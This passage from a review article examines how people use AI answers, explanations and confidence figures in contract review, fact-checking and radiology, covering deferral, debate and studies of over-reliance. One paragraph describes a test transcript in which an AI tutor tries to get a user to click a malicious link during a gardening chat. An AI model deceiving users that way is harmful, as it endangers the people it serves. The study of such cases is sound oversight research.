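| Highlights | 9.6 | 87.0% | 14.8% | not reported | 0.6% |
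| Training examples | 10.0 | 86.3% | 15.4% | not reported | 0.0% |

In every condition, people with the AI scored at least 9.5 F1 points below the AI alone, partly because they often didn't look at its answer. In the first three conditions, they revealed it in little more than half of the cases. They were also moderately to highly confident on average, even when they were wrong.

The feedback condition is the right comparison for the two explanation conditions, because all three included feedback. Compared with feedback alone, accuracy when the AI was right rose from 84.2% to 87.0% with highlights and 86.3% with training examples. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 26.9% to 14.8% with highlights and 15.4% with training examples. Taken at face value, these differences mean that the explanations persuaded reviewers to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Highlights would then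 raise overall accuracy only if the AI were right in more than 81% of cases, where the 2.8-point gain balances the 12.1-point loss.

But the samples are too small to establish even that. The percentages fit 7 right answers out of 26 with feedback alone, 4 out of 27 with highlights and 4 out of 26 with training examples, so the apparent harm is a difference of three judgments. If highlights had no effect, a gap that size would occur by chance about one time in three. The role condition, which had no explanations, scored just as low (14.3%). The gains when the AI was right are based on about 200 judgments per condition, but they are also small enough to be due to chance.

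A count of changed answers tells more. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues recorded what happened to people's first answers once they had seen highlights:

- When the AI was right and the first answer wrong, people corrected 11 of 46 answers.
- When the AI was wrong and the first answer right, they gave up 3 of 8.
- When both were right, they changed 15 of 323 answers to wrong ones.

So people gained 11 right answers and lost 18. When the AI was right, they were right about 88% of the time before they saw the highlights and 86% afterwards. The highlights are therefore unlikely to explain why this condition scored higher than feedback alone. The second screen also showed the AI's answer and confidence to people who had not revealed them earlier.

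*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making (2026)* reports a similar result from a study in which participants did first answer without the AI. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and explanations did not raise it further, although participants knew that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

### A confidence figure that did not track accuracy

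The Utah researchers corrected Flan-T5's probabilities by temperature scaling, the standard method from the first section. They plotted the corrected probabilities against the model's accuracy and found no clear relationship. Yet they told participants in the instructions that the figure was the probability that the AI was right.

Because the AI's confidence figure was uninformative, reviewers would have gained nothing by relying on the AI when the figure was high and checking harder when it was low. The study shows how people did with reasons alongside an uninformative figure, but leaves open whether reasons help alongside an informative one. It also can't show the effect of the figure itself, because every condition included it.

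The type of answer was a better guide. Flan-T5 was right about 93% of the time when it answered that a statement followed from the contract or was not mentioned, but only 69% of the time when it answered "contradicts". The instructions in the training-examples condition listed the AI's "accuracy" for contradictions as 75%, which matches its F1 score but overstates how often its "contradicts" answers were right.

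Newer models have not solved this problem on the same contracts. In *Breaking Bureaucracy*, Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They checked whether each model gave its chosen label a higher probability when the label was right. Only the two smallest Gemma 4 models did so reliably for all three labels. The most accurate model, Gemma 4 26B, did not do so reliably for any of them. The models wrote an explanation before the label, so the explanation may have almost determined the label, and the label's probability may then have added little information about whether it was right.

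Asking a model the same question repeatedly works better. Zhang and colleagues took one statement about each of 93 contracts and asked each of four models about it 12 times, varying the form of the request. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all 12 times for 76 of the statements, and 70 of those answers (92%) were right. On the other 17, its answers were right about half the time. A reviewer could use that difference to decide which answers to spend seven minutes checking, although the model gave the same wrong answer every time for six statements.

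### Wrong answers and wrong labels

In a second study, the Utah researchers gave 43 participants two cases each, all of which the AI had got wrong, with highlights or training examples. They warned participants that the AI had most likely made a mistake. The participants completed 73 judgments and got 25 right, an F1 of 34.2%. Someone who believed the warning, ruled out the AI's answer and guessed between the other two would have got about half right.

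Several participants objected that the answers marked as correct were wrong. One researcher then rechecked 29 cases in which participants had explained how they used the highlights, and changed the label in 11. In one case the statement was that the receiving party may keep some confidential information after returning or destroying the rest. The official label was "not mentioned", but the contract required the receiving party, on request, to return the information and confirm in writing that it had not knowingly kept any. The AI's answer was that this contradicted the statement, and the participant and the researcher agreed.

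With the new labels, the participants' F1 on the 29 cases rose from 34.9% to 79.4%, and the AI's rose from 0% to 27.3%. The participants' gain is probably overstated. The researcher changed a label only when agreeing with the participant's reasoning, so the recheck could raise the participants' score but not lower it.

Even so, many of the AI's apparent errors were probably errors in the labels. The model's answer differed from the label in 237 of the 2,091 test cases. If 11 in 29 of those labels were wrong, about 90 would need changing, or 4% of the test set. A few bad labels can make up a large share of a model's apparent errors while hardly affecting its overall score.

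Faulty labels also undermine the main experiment's results for cases where the AI was counted as wrong. Each condition had about 26 such cases, and at the same rate about ten of them would have a faulty label, which is more than enough to obscure a difference of three judgments. Some participants who seemed to accept a wrong answer from the AI may have read the contract correctly.

The participants' comments are more encouraging about highlights. Their most common comment, made in about half of their 55 explanations, was that the highlights or examples had led them to relevant passages. In about 10% of the comments, participants called the material irrelevant or misleading. The AI often seems to have picked out the right clause but drawn the wrong conclusion from it. In that case, the highlight is worth following to find the evidence, even for a reviewer who distrusts the answer.

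### Letting the AI decide most cases

Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues argue for deferral, in which the AI decides some cases alone and sends the rest to people. They estimate what this could achieve if a perfect deferral model sent experts exactly the 237 cases that the AI got wrong. The AI would get all its remaining cases right, and the experts would get 34.2% of theirs:

88.7% × 100% + 11.3% × 34.2% = 92.6%

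That is 13.9 points better than the best of the five conditions. At 212 seconds per case, experts would spend 14 hours on the test set instead of 123.

The estimate depends on knowing in advance which answers are wrong, and the researchers were far from able to do this. They tried Llama-2-13B-Chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o as deferral models. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had fine-tuned for the job, caught the most Flan-T5 errors, at 30%. But it also flagged 30% of the right answers, so sending experts a random 30% of cases would have worked as well. Experts would spend about 37 hours reviewing the cases it flagged in the full test set and never see 70% of the errors. Adding the highlighted words to a deferral model's input made it catch fewer errors.

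Imperfect sorting may still save some time. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge) (2025)*, which has a language model assess legal answers so that people review fewer of them, estimates a saving of 30%. Deferral based on the AI's confidence did work in the fact-checking research covered in the next section.

### Whether checking makes the AI unnecessary

The Utah researchers think deferral is more promising because they see a dilemma in asking experts to judge every answer. An expert can tell whether the AI is right only by putting real effort into the contract, and by then no longer needs the AI. Showing more information beside the AI's answer would then help little.

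This depends on how much work it takes to check an answer. If the AI answers that a contract contradicts a statement, it can cite the clause, and the expert can read one paragraph instead of 1,650 words. If it answers that the contract doesn't mention something, it has no clause to cite, and the expert has to search the whole text. The argument is strong for these "not mentioned" cases, which make up 43% of ContractNLI's test judgments, and much weaker for the rest. The Utah highlights were also a poor test of quick checking, since they could cover anything from 80 to 330 words in a typical contract. In a court-review trial by Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, law students became both faster and more accurate when they had exact quotations to check.

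The argument also assumes that effort makes an expert nearly always right. If careful experts still make mistakes that the AI avoids, as in the first section's 90/80 example, then a disagreement is a good reason to look again, however hard the expert has worked. There is little evidence that these participants would do well alone. Before the main experiment, the researchers gave five people one short and one long contract each to judge without the AI. All five judged the short one correctly, and four judged the long one correctly. Every condition in the main experiment included the AI, so it can't show whether the AI's help made people better or worse.

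Deferral does not avoid the difficulty either, because a deferral model has to identify which answers are likely to be wrong. An AI that could do this could instead show experts an informative confidence figure, and they could check the doubtful answers carefully and the others briefly. In the Utah study, neither Flan-T5's confidence figure nor the best deferral model identified which answers were likely to be wrong.

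## Fact-checkers shown different parts of the AI's output

Google DeepMind built a fact-checking system whose confidence figure, unlike the one the contract reviewers had, helped identify which answers to doubt. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, first used that figure to choose which of the AI's answers people should check, and then varied how much of the AI's output those people saw. The researchers recruited raters on Prolific rather than professional fact-checkers, screened them for general competence but not for skill at fact-checking, and set no time limit per item. The study therefore doesn't test experts working under time pressure. Its strength is that it separates search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence, which most experiments show together.

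### The task and the 50 samples

Raters judged 1,918 individual sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an answer about green lakes, was that nutrients such as phosphorus act as fertilisers for algae. Three people trained in fact-checking had labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority label counted as correct.

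The researchers fine-tuned the AI, Gemini 1.5 Pro (a 2024 model), on fact-checks written by trained people. It split a sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, explained whether the quotations supported each claim, and gave a verdict on the whole sentence.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded the runs with a faulty format, which left about 33. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that gave it as the AI's confidence. If 20 of 33 runs ended in "accurate", the AI's answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence. Because there were only two possible verdicts, confidence could not fall below 50%. Jain and colleagues found the confidence figures fairly well calibrated.

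### Leaving the confident answers to the AI

Under their deferral rule, the AI's verdict stood when its confidence was above 62%, and people decided all other cases. In the example, the sentence would go to people if 20 of the 33 runs agreed, but stay with the AI if 21 did.

The AI alone was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual people working without it were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among about five of them was right on 80.6%. Using the AI's verdicts where it was confident and people's majority votes on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%. This shows complementarity, though the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 points.

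The whole gain came from 280 sentences, about 15% of the set. On these, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the people's majority vote was right 71.3% of the time, a difference of 30 sentences. On the other 1,638, the AI was right about 92% of the time, so people had little to add. The rule works only if the AI's confidence figure falls where its accuracy falls, and people's accuracy falls less on the same sentences. The Utah contract study did not meet the first condition.

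The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same data they used to report the result, which probably makes the result look slightly better than it is. The exact cut-off does not seem to matter much, though, since other cut-offs below 74% also beat the AI alone.

When the people who handled the 280 sentences could see the AI's search results and quotations, the combination reached 91.3%. This isn't a fair test of whether the evidence added the extra two points, because many of these raters had practice. The researchers had opened the experiment to everyone who had taken part before, to collect enough ratings for a majority vote. In a later wave, practised raters who saw nothing from the AI brought the combination to 90.3%.

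### Ten groups and 280 doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues ran ten versions of the task with separate groups of raters to find out which parts of the AI's output help. One group worked unaided, eight saw different selections from the output, and one saw a debate. All could search the web themselves. Raters answered only once, with any AI output already on the screen, so the study compares groups and cannot measure how often raters correctly switched or kept their answers. The researchers counted a group as over-reliant if it did worse than the unaided group on sentences the AI had got wrong.

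The confidence figure appeared as a label and a number, such as "low (65%)", and the instructions described it as the likelihood that the AI's rating was right. It never exceeded 62% on the 280 sentences, so every rater who saw a figure for those sentences saw that the AI's confidence was low. That low confidence was justified.

| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
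|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Verdict and confidence | about 68% | about 77% | about 53% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | about 69% | 84% | about 47% |
| Debate | 64.9% | about 69% | about 59% |

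("About" marks estimates that follow from the published regression coefficients and the other figures. One caption in the paper puts the unaided group at 69.3% overall, but the statistical tests use 67.3%, and so do the split results.)

The three remaining groups saw either the verdict alone or some combination of reasoning and confidence without the verdict. Overall, none differed clearly from the unaided group.

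Search results with evidence were the only display that improved overall accuracy by more than chance would easily explain. They helped when the AI's verdict was right and did no harm when it was wrong. That makes sense if the AI often found the right web pages but misjudged them, much as the contract model seems to have highlighted the right clause but drawn the wrong conclusion. Search results alone had no measurable effect, so the AI's choice of a few quotations from them was the useful part.

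This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers compared nine displays with the unaided group. If none of the displays had any effect, the chance that at least one would look this good could be as high as one in five. Raters shown evidence also did not do significantly better than those shown the full output, though they did beat those shown only a verdict and a confidence figure and those shown the debate.

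### How far a verdict with reasons pulled people

The two displays that combined reasoning with a verdict produced the highest accuracy when the AI was right and the lowest when it was wrong. The one without a confidence figure raised accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong.

Those changes were similar in size, but the share of raters who would have disagreed with the AI differed. When the AI was right, 29% of unaided ratings were wrong, and the display in effect corrected about half of them. When the AI was wrong, 61.5% of unaided ratings were right, and the display in effect overturned about a quarter of them. These are net differences between groups, because raters who saw the display gave no answer beforehand. The raters were not following the AI blindly, since a right verdict with its reasons was roughly twice as likely as a wrong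 one to move someone who would have disagreed with it.

They still gained almost nothing overall, because the choice of sentences put the AI at a disadvantage. The unaided results imply that an average rater and the AI would disagree on about 42% of the 280 sentences, and that the AI would be right in only about 42% of those disagreements, compared with 69% in the first section's 90/80 example.

The table also compares an AI that shows only its verdict and confidence with one that adds reasoning and evidence. Showing the verdict and confidence corrected about a fifth of the wrong ratings and overturned about one in seven of the right ones. Adding reasoning and evidence raised those shares to more than two-fifths and nearly a quarter, while overall accuracy went only from about 68% to about 69%. The added material roughly doubled the AI's influence without making people much more selective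 about when to follow it. These estimates have wide margins, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of the reasons from that of the evidence, because the researchers never showed a verdict and confidence with reasoning but no quotations.

Adding the confidence figure to a verdict that already had reasons changed accuracy much less. Fact-checkers were two points less accurate when the AI was right and perhaps two points more accurate when it was wrong. A low figure should have these effects because it gives people reason to doubt the AI, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

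Jain and colleagues conclude that people lean too heavily on a verdict when anything else accompanies it, because raters over-relied on a verdict shown with confidence, while the loss from a verdict alone was not statistically significant. The evidence for this is thin. The loss with confidence only just reached significance (p = 0.042), and the loss from the verdict alone may have been almost as large. One result falling on each side of the usual threshold doesn't show that the two differ. The data do suggest that a low and fairly accurate confidence figure failed to protect people from wrong verdicts, perhaps because a figure of 58% still favours the AI's answer, and raters have a reason to ignore it only if they know their own chances are better.

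A bonus for accuracy did not solve the problem either. In a repeat of three of the conditions, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. Unaided raters improved from 61% to 67% on the sentences the AI had got wrong, but raters who saw evidence, reasoning and a verdict were still far less accurate on those sentences, at about 42%. With the bonus, raters who saw only evidence no longer had a clear advantage over unaided raters (72.4% against 68.9%).

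### Debate, and the time it all took

In the debate condition, raters saw two complete outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate, with no confidence figures. Some AI safety researchers favor debate because they hope a person can judge between two arguments on a question too hard to answer directly. Outputs for both sides were easy to find for these sentences, because the AI's confidence was 62% or less, meaning at least 38% of its runs had ended in the opposite verdict. The researchers showed the highest-scoring run on each side.

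Raters who saw both sides did not over-rely on the AI, but they also didn't benefit from it when it was right. Their overall accuracy was the lowest of the ten groups, although not significantly below that of the unaided group. Jain and colleagues suspect that many people ignored the material, which was twice as long as the next longest display. The researchers also had not trained the model to argue for an assigned side, so a better debate might help raters more.

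The amount raters have to read matters even more with a deadline, because reading takes time from their own search. Raters in this study had no fixed time limit. Every kind of assistance made them slower than working unaided. Search results alone took the longest, evidence also added a good deal of time, and showing the confidence figure seemed to slow raters further, especially when it appeared with the reasoning. The first experiment's 800 paid hours produced roughly 10,000 unaided ratings, or a little under five minutes each, including the tutorial.

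### When the raters had practice

Jain and colleagues later repeated four of the conditions on all 1,918 sentences and let earlier participants return. This time, individual unaided raters got 82.7% of the whole set right, up from 75.1%, and 74.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3%.

On the doubtful sentences, showing raters evidence no longer improved their accuracy. Raters who saw the full output, with verdict, reasons and confidence, got 70.0% right, significantly fewer than those who had no AI help. In the first wave, the same display had made little difference to accuracy. When the confidence figure was removed from the full output, raters' accuracy was not clearly different from that of raters with no help.

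The odds formula in the first section suggests why. Against a rater who is right 74% of the time, an AI that is right 60.5% of the time should win only about 35% of disagreements, if their errors are independent. The more accurate the person, the more often the AI is wrong when they disagree. Experts should be more accurate still, so on cases where the AI is weak, its verdict and reasons may do more harm when shown to an expert than to a novice.

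There are several reasons not to rely too heavily on that. The practised raters were not experts. They had done more of one task, and those who came back may have been the better raters to begin with. An expert might also notice sooner when a quotation does not support the conclusion, which would make the AI's reasons more useful. The raters also saw different sentences. Those in the earlier comparison saw only sentences on which the AI's confidence was 75% or lower, while the practised raters worked through the whole set, where the AI was usually confident and right. These raters may have learned to trust the AI on the easy sentences and then trusted it on the hard ones too.

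The result also applies only to cases where the AI is less accurate than the person using it. Across all 1,918 sentences, raters with the AI's help were more accurate than raters without it, but less accurate than the AI alone. The result therefore doesn't cover a doctor whose AI is right more often than the doctor across all cases.

Other studies of repeated AI use found both harms and benefits. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) followed people who discussed news items with an AI over four weeks. Passive agreement rose from 23% to 28.5% of their behaviour in the conversations, and their own ability to spot fake items declined. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), practice with an AI made people better at using it. Participants in a cancer-diagnosis task got 67.8% right with no AI at any stage, 75.5% with an AI they first used during the task, and 81.3% if they had also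 trained with it. Those who trained with the AI and then worked alone got 71.0%.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) proposes measuring the effect of first using an aid separately from how that effect changes with further use. An aid that does harm at first may only need a training period, and one that helps may later stop helping. Most of the experiments on confidence and reasons last an hour or less, so they can measure only the effect of first use.

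### Five minutes per claim

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that put a time limit on a similar task. The 208 participants, recruited through Prolific, were again not experts. They saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a certainty figure and a verdict from Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model. They had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or ask for more research, and could click to open two documents of evidence. A third of the participants also got prose reasons for the verdict, a third got prose reasons for the AI's certainty or doubt, and the rest got neither.

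The study set a time limit because, in pilot sessions without one, people read the evidence, made up their own minds and largely ignored the AI. The evidence and explanations disappeared after five minutes, and participants then had to decide. But the whole session took 30 minutes on average, so most people can't have been very rushed.

Participants used the AI's verdict in 73% of cases when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. The kind of explanation made no significant difference:

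| Explanation | Used the verdict when right | Used the verdict when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 36% |
| Reasons for the verdict | 76% | 39% |
| Reasons for the certainty | 71% | 32% |

Fact-checkers who saw reasons for the verdict again agreed with the AI slightly more often, whether it was right or wrong, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. Warren and colleagues think access to the documents may have made up for the missing explanations, and that errors are easier to spot in explanations tied to quotations than in a fluent summary.

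People used 63% of the AI's verdicts with high certainty and 47% of those with low certainty. Following the certainty figure could not have helped them, because the researchers had chosen the claims so that certainty was high as often when the AI was wrong as when it was right. Ordinary users evidently respond to a confidence figure without any training, so whether it helps or harms them depends on whether it is informative.

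Participants also read less of the evidence when they had an explanation. They opened all of it 55% to 57% of the time with prose reasons, compared with 83% without an explanation, and made decisions of about the same quality. Under real time pressure, less reading might be the main benefit of a rationale, as long as it represents the evidence fairly. Warren and colleagues warn that an explanation built on cherry-picked quotations could be very persuasive, and harder to catch when the documents are long.

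### A follow-up in which deferral barely worked

In May 2026, a larger team directed by Jain published a follow-up that tested deferral on a much wider range of material. Its 1,886 items included factual questions, long reading passages, logic puzzles, graduate-level science and transcripts in which an AI might be deceiving its user. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The 420 people who answered without its help were again online workers, who had experience evaluating AI output but no expertise in most of the subjects. A red border appeared after ten minutes on a question, but they could keep working.

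The team used part of the data to set the deferral rules and tested them on 952 other items. The AI got 68.9% of these right, and the people's majority vote got 49.9%. The best combination of the two got 69.3%, which is 0.4 percentage points more than the AI alone, or about four items. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

The AI was wrong and the majority of people right on only 8.9% of items, so even perfect sorting of items between the AI and people would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which items those were. The team reports that confidence was spread similarly over right and wrong answers, and every sorting rule left at least 93% of the items with the AI.

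The failure was not the same on every task. On a set of 180 factual search questions, the task closest to the original study, deferral raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%, the same 1.6-point gain as before, though the sample was small. On the deception transcripts, none of the 39 methods the team used to calculate confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Across all the material, deception transcripts included, the best method ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 80% of the time. Some of that may reflect differences in difficulty between datasets, which don't help in choosing between two cases of the same kind.

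The team then tried two forms of help on items where the AI's confidence was low. In one, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation but no confidence figure. On the 122 test items, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, close to the AI's own 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from items where the AI's main answer was right. Accuracy on those items rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items where the main answer was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People adopted one of the AI's suggestions in 77% of cases when the AI was right and in 61% when it was wrong.

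The other method split each question into smaller ones, answered those on which the AI was confident, and left the rest to people. It did not raise individual accuracy overall, and it failed completely on the deception transcripts. In one of these, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a chat about gardening. The system wrote ten questions about gardening and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

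Showing people two suggested answers helped most when it made checking easier. On long reading passages, individual accuracy rose from 35% to 54%, apparently because people with a candidate answer knew what to look for in the text. The suggestions helped less when someone had already formed a firm view from a first reading. The order of the suggestions also mattered. On some of the science and logic questions, the AI's second suggestion was right, but people seem to have fixed on the first.

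## Radiologists reading a language model's diagnosis and reasons

Radiologists have the expertise that the online fact-checkers lacked, and two studies from 2026 gave them a diagnosis with written reasons from a language model. Both studies are relevant to earlier proposals for reducing automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough scrutiny. In 2023 RSNA, which publishes the journal *Radiology*, reported that the researcher Dratsch had suggested showing users the probability of each AI output and teaching them how the system reasons.

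### Ten readers, 100 chest cases and two models

Jiyoung Song, Taehee Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital published their study in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers judged 100 chest cases, which included X-rays, CT, MRI and PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap* reports that the cases came from a Korean teaching series and that each case's author set the correct diagnosis. Readers first worked alone. In a second session, they used one of two AI models, assigned at random, and saw multiple-choice diagnoses along with the model's rationale.

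OpenAI's GPT-5 got 76% of the diagnoses right using clinical information and a radiologist's written description of the images. The older GPT-4o got 27% right using the same clinical information and the images themselves. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* attributes the improvement to the written descriptions, but the model changed as well, so the study cannot separate the two causes. Neither news report mentions a time limit or any record of how long the readers took.

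The main outcome was "adequate interaction" between reader and model. The reports don't define it, but it presumably means accepting the AI's suggestion when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They also don't define model confidence or show that readers saw a confidence figure on screen. Rationale quality was scored out of 5.

### What the odds ratios mean

Song and colleagues report their results as odds ratios. An odds ratio of 3.82 turns even odds (1 to 1) into 3.82 to 1, or a 79% chance. The table shows how each reported ratio would change a 50% chance.

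| A step up in | Changes the odds of | Odds ratio | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model confidence | Adequate interaction | 3.82 | 79% |
| Reader expertise | Adequate interaction | 2.06 | 67% |
| Rationale quality | Rejecting a right suggestion | 0.79 | 44% |
| Rationale quality | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 1.71 | 63% |
| Reader expertise | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.54 | 35% |
| Reader's own confidence | Accepting a wrong suggestion | 0.80 | 44% |

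A step in rationale quality is probably one point on the five-point scale, but a step in model confidence could be anything from one percentage point to the full gap between "low" and "high". So the larger ratio for confidence does not mean that confidence mattered more than expertise.

When the AI's rationale was better, readers rejected fewer of its right suggestions but accepted more of its wrong ones, and the link was stronger when the AI was wrong. If readers start with a 50% chance of each error, a better rationale would prevent about 6 errors per hundred right suggestions and cause about 13 per hundred wrong ones. It would therefore reduce total errors only if the AI were right more than 69% of the time. Readers would make about one fewer error per hundred cases with GPT-5's accuracy, but eight more with GPT-4o's.

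A step up in expertise roughly cancelled the added influence of a better rationale for a wrong answer (1.71 × 0.54 = 0.92). In the fact-checking experiments, practised raters seemed to lose more from the AI's full output than newcomers did, but among these radiologists, the more expert readers were less likely to go wrong with the AI. Part of that may have nothing to do with spotting bad arguments, since an expert who already has the right diagnosis can reject a wrong suggestion without reading the reasons.

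Song and colleagues also found that the link between model confidence and adequate interaction was weaker among experts, with an odds ratio of 0.79. If this is a statistical interaction term, as it appears to be, it multiplies the odds ratio for confidence, giving 3.82 × 0.79, or about 3.0. A 50% chance of adequate interaction would then rise to 75% for an expert, compared with 79% for a less expert reader, so the link with confidence remained strong even for experts. RT Medical attributes the weaker link to specialists having their own hypothesis and treating the model as a counterpoint.

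### Two persuasive rationales

Both of the study's published examples had highly rated rationales. In one, a 50-year-old woman had a lump on the front of the chest wall. The correct diagnosis was a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the membrane around the lungs. The AI's diagnosis was synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its rationale, which scored 4 out of 5, described a well-defined nodule that spanned the pleura and the space between the ribs and took up contrast dye strongly but unevenly. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis.

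The other patient was a 61-year-old man with diabetes, a cough and breathlessness. The AI correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection, and its rationale scored 5 out of 5. The AI cited a "reverse halo" on the CT scans, a hazy patch with a denser ring around it, and cavities that had grown quickly. Three of the five readers had chosen a wrong diagnosis before they saw the AI's diagnosis and rationale, and all five chose the right one afterwards.

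The two rationales scored almost the same, but their facts differ in how well they distinguish one diagnosis from another. A solitary fibrous tumour can also be well defined, sit on the pleura and take up dye unevenly, so everything the AI wrote about the woman's scan could be true without favouring its answer. A reverse halo in a patient with diabetes points much more specifically to mucormycosis. Radiologists who checked the first rationale against the image would have found the nodule as described. To catch the error, they had to know enough about both tumours to judge whether the nodule would look different if the AI were wrong. This may be why expertise protected readers. It also qualifies the advice to prefer rationales with checkable facts, since a fact can be accurate without favouring either diagnosis.

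The sarcoma case is weaker evidence of persuasion than it seems. AuntMinnie does not report the readers' first answers for it, so some of the four may have suspected synovial sarcoma before the AI suggested it.

### Whether confidence itself made the difference

The study randomly assigned readers to models. Neither account describes randomizing confidence or rationale quality, and the model's output for each case seems to have determined both. The odds ratios therefore show associations, and case difficulty could explain much of them.

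Differences in case difficulty could produce an odds ratio not far below the reported 3.82, even if the AI's confidence had no effect on readers. In a hypothetical set of cases, half are easy. The AI is highly confident in 80% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, and readers respond well to it in 90% of the easy cases and 50% of the hard ones, regardless of its confidence. Readers would then respond well in 82% of the high-confidence cases and 58% of the low-confidence cases, an odds ratio of 3.3.

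The gap between the two models could have a similar effect. A reader who accepted every suggestion would respond adequately 76% of the time with GPT-5 and 27% with GPT-4o, an odds ratio of 8.6 without any judgment by the reader. If GPT-5 was also the more confident model, high confidence would correlate with good outcomes simply because it marked the better AI. Song and colleagues adjusted for several variables at once, but the news reports don't list them. The result suggests that model confidence carried some information, though it does not show that displaying the confidence helped.

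Easy cases are a poorer explanation for the findings on rationale quality. They would explain why readers rejected fewer right suggestions when the rationale was good, but not why they accepted more wrong ones. A different confounder could explain that, since some wrong diagnoses are close to the truth, which makes them easy to argue for and easy for a radiologist to reach alone. Synovial sarcoma may be one of these. To rule out this confounder, researchers would have to randomly assign readers a strong or a weak rationale for the same wrong diagnosis.

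When a model such as GPT-5 works from a written description, the radiologist who disagrees with it may also have written that description, which makes the disagreement harder to settle. AuntMinnie reports a study in which 12 readers described 40 brain MRI scans and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 suggested diagnoses from those descriptions. The model's accuracy closely followed the quality of the descriptions. An AI used this way can catch a mistake in reasoning from the findings, but it can't catch a lesion the radiologist overlooked, because the description won't mention it. Such help may be most useful to people who see the signs but don't know which diagnosis they suggest. According to Omnicuris, another study by Song and colleagues found that AI help based on readers' own text raised accuracy particularly among residents, doctors still in specialist training.

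### A short answer, a list or step-by-step reasoning

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) varied the AI's reasons at random. It tested 101 American radiologists with an average of almost 14 years of medical experience. They typed a diagnosis for each of 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, based on a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group of 24 worked without AI. The others saw advice from an early 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, which was well out of date when the experiment ran in late 2025.

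The advice came in one of three formats. The short answer gave a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The list gave five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a brief justification. The step-by-step format went through the reasoning behind a single diagnosis. None included a confidence figure.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists in the group | 24 | 30 | 23 |
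| Average length in words | 63 | 209 | 189 |
| AI's own accuracy | 75% | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 80% |
| Radiologists' gain over the unaided group, in points | 5.0 | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was right | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Gave the AI's diagnosis when it was wrong | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover advice with correct and incorrect explanations. For the list, the last two rows refer to its first item.)

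Only step-by-step reasoning improved on the unaided group by more than chance would easily explain. It also beat the short answer by 7.2 points, although the uncertainty range is wide, from 0.3 to 14.2 points. The AI alone did better than every group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists spot the AI's errors. Their results support this when the reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the short answer. Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 30% of cases with full reasoning and in 25% to 31% with hardly any. With full reasoning, they agreed with the AI more often when it was right and about as often when it was wrong. In the terms of the contract and fact-checking experiments, that is better than pure persuasion, but it doesn't show that radiologists used the reasons to find mistakes.

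Whether the explanation was correct also mattered less than it would have if radiologists had been checking it. When the AI's diagnosis was right and came with a step-by-step explanation, radiologists gave the same diagnosis in 91% of cases if the explanation was correct and 94% if it was flawed.

Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from more accurate advice. GPT-4 got 16 of 20 diagnoses right when asked to reason step by step, compared with 15 when it gave a short answer and 13 when it gave a list, counting only the first item. Step-by-step reasoning kept its lead over both other formats when the researchers adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. But that adjustment depends on few cases, because GPT-4 made only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each format.

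Another check included only the cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally correct, or equally incorrect, in every format. The published percentages are consistent with eight of the 20 cases meeting this condition. On these, unaided radiologists got 78% right, those with the short answer 90%, those with step-by-step reasoning 94% and those with the list 96%. The AI was probably right in all or nearly all of them. Radiologists did no worse with the list than with step-by-step reasoning on these cases, so the overall lead of step-by-step reasoning comes from the other 12, where the quality of the advice differed between formats.

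### How a list can mislead

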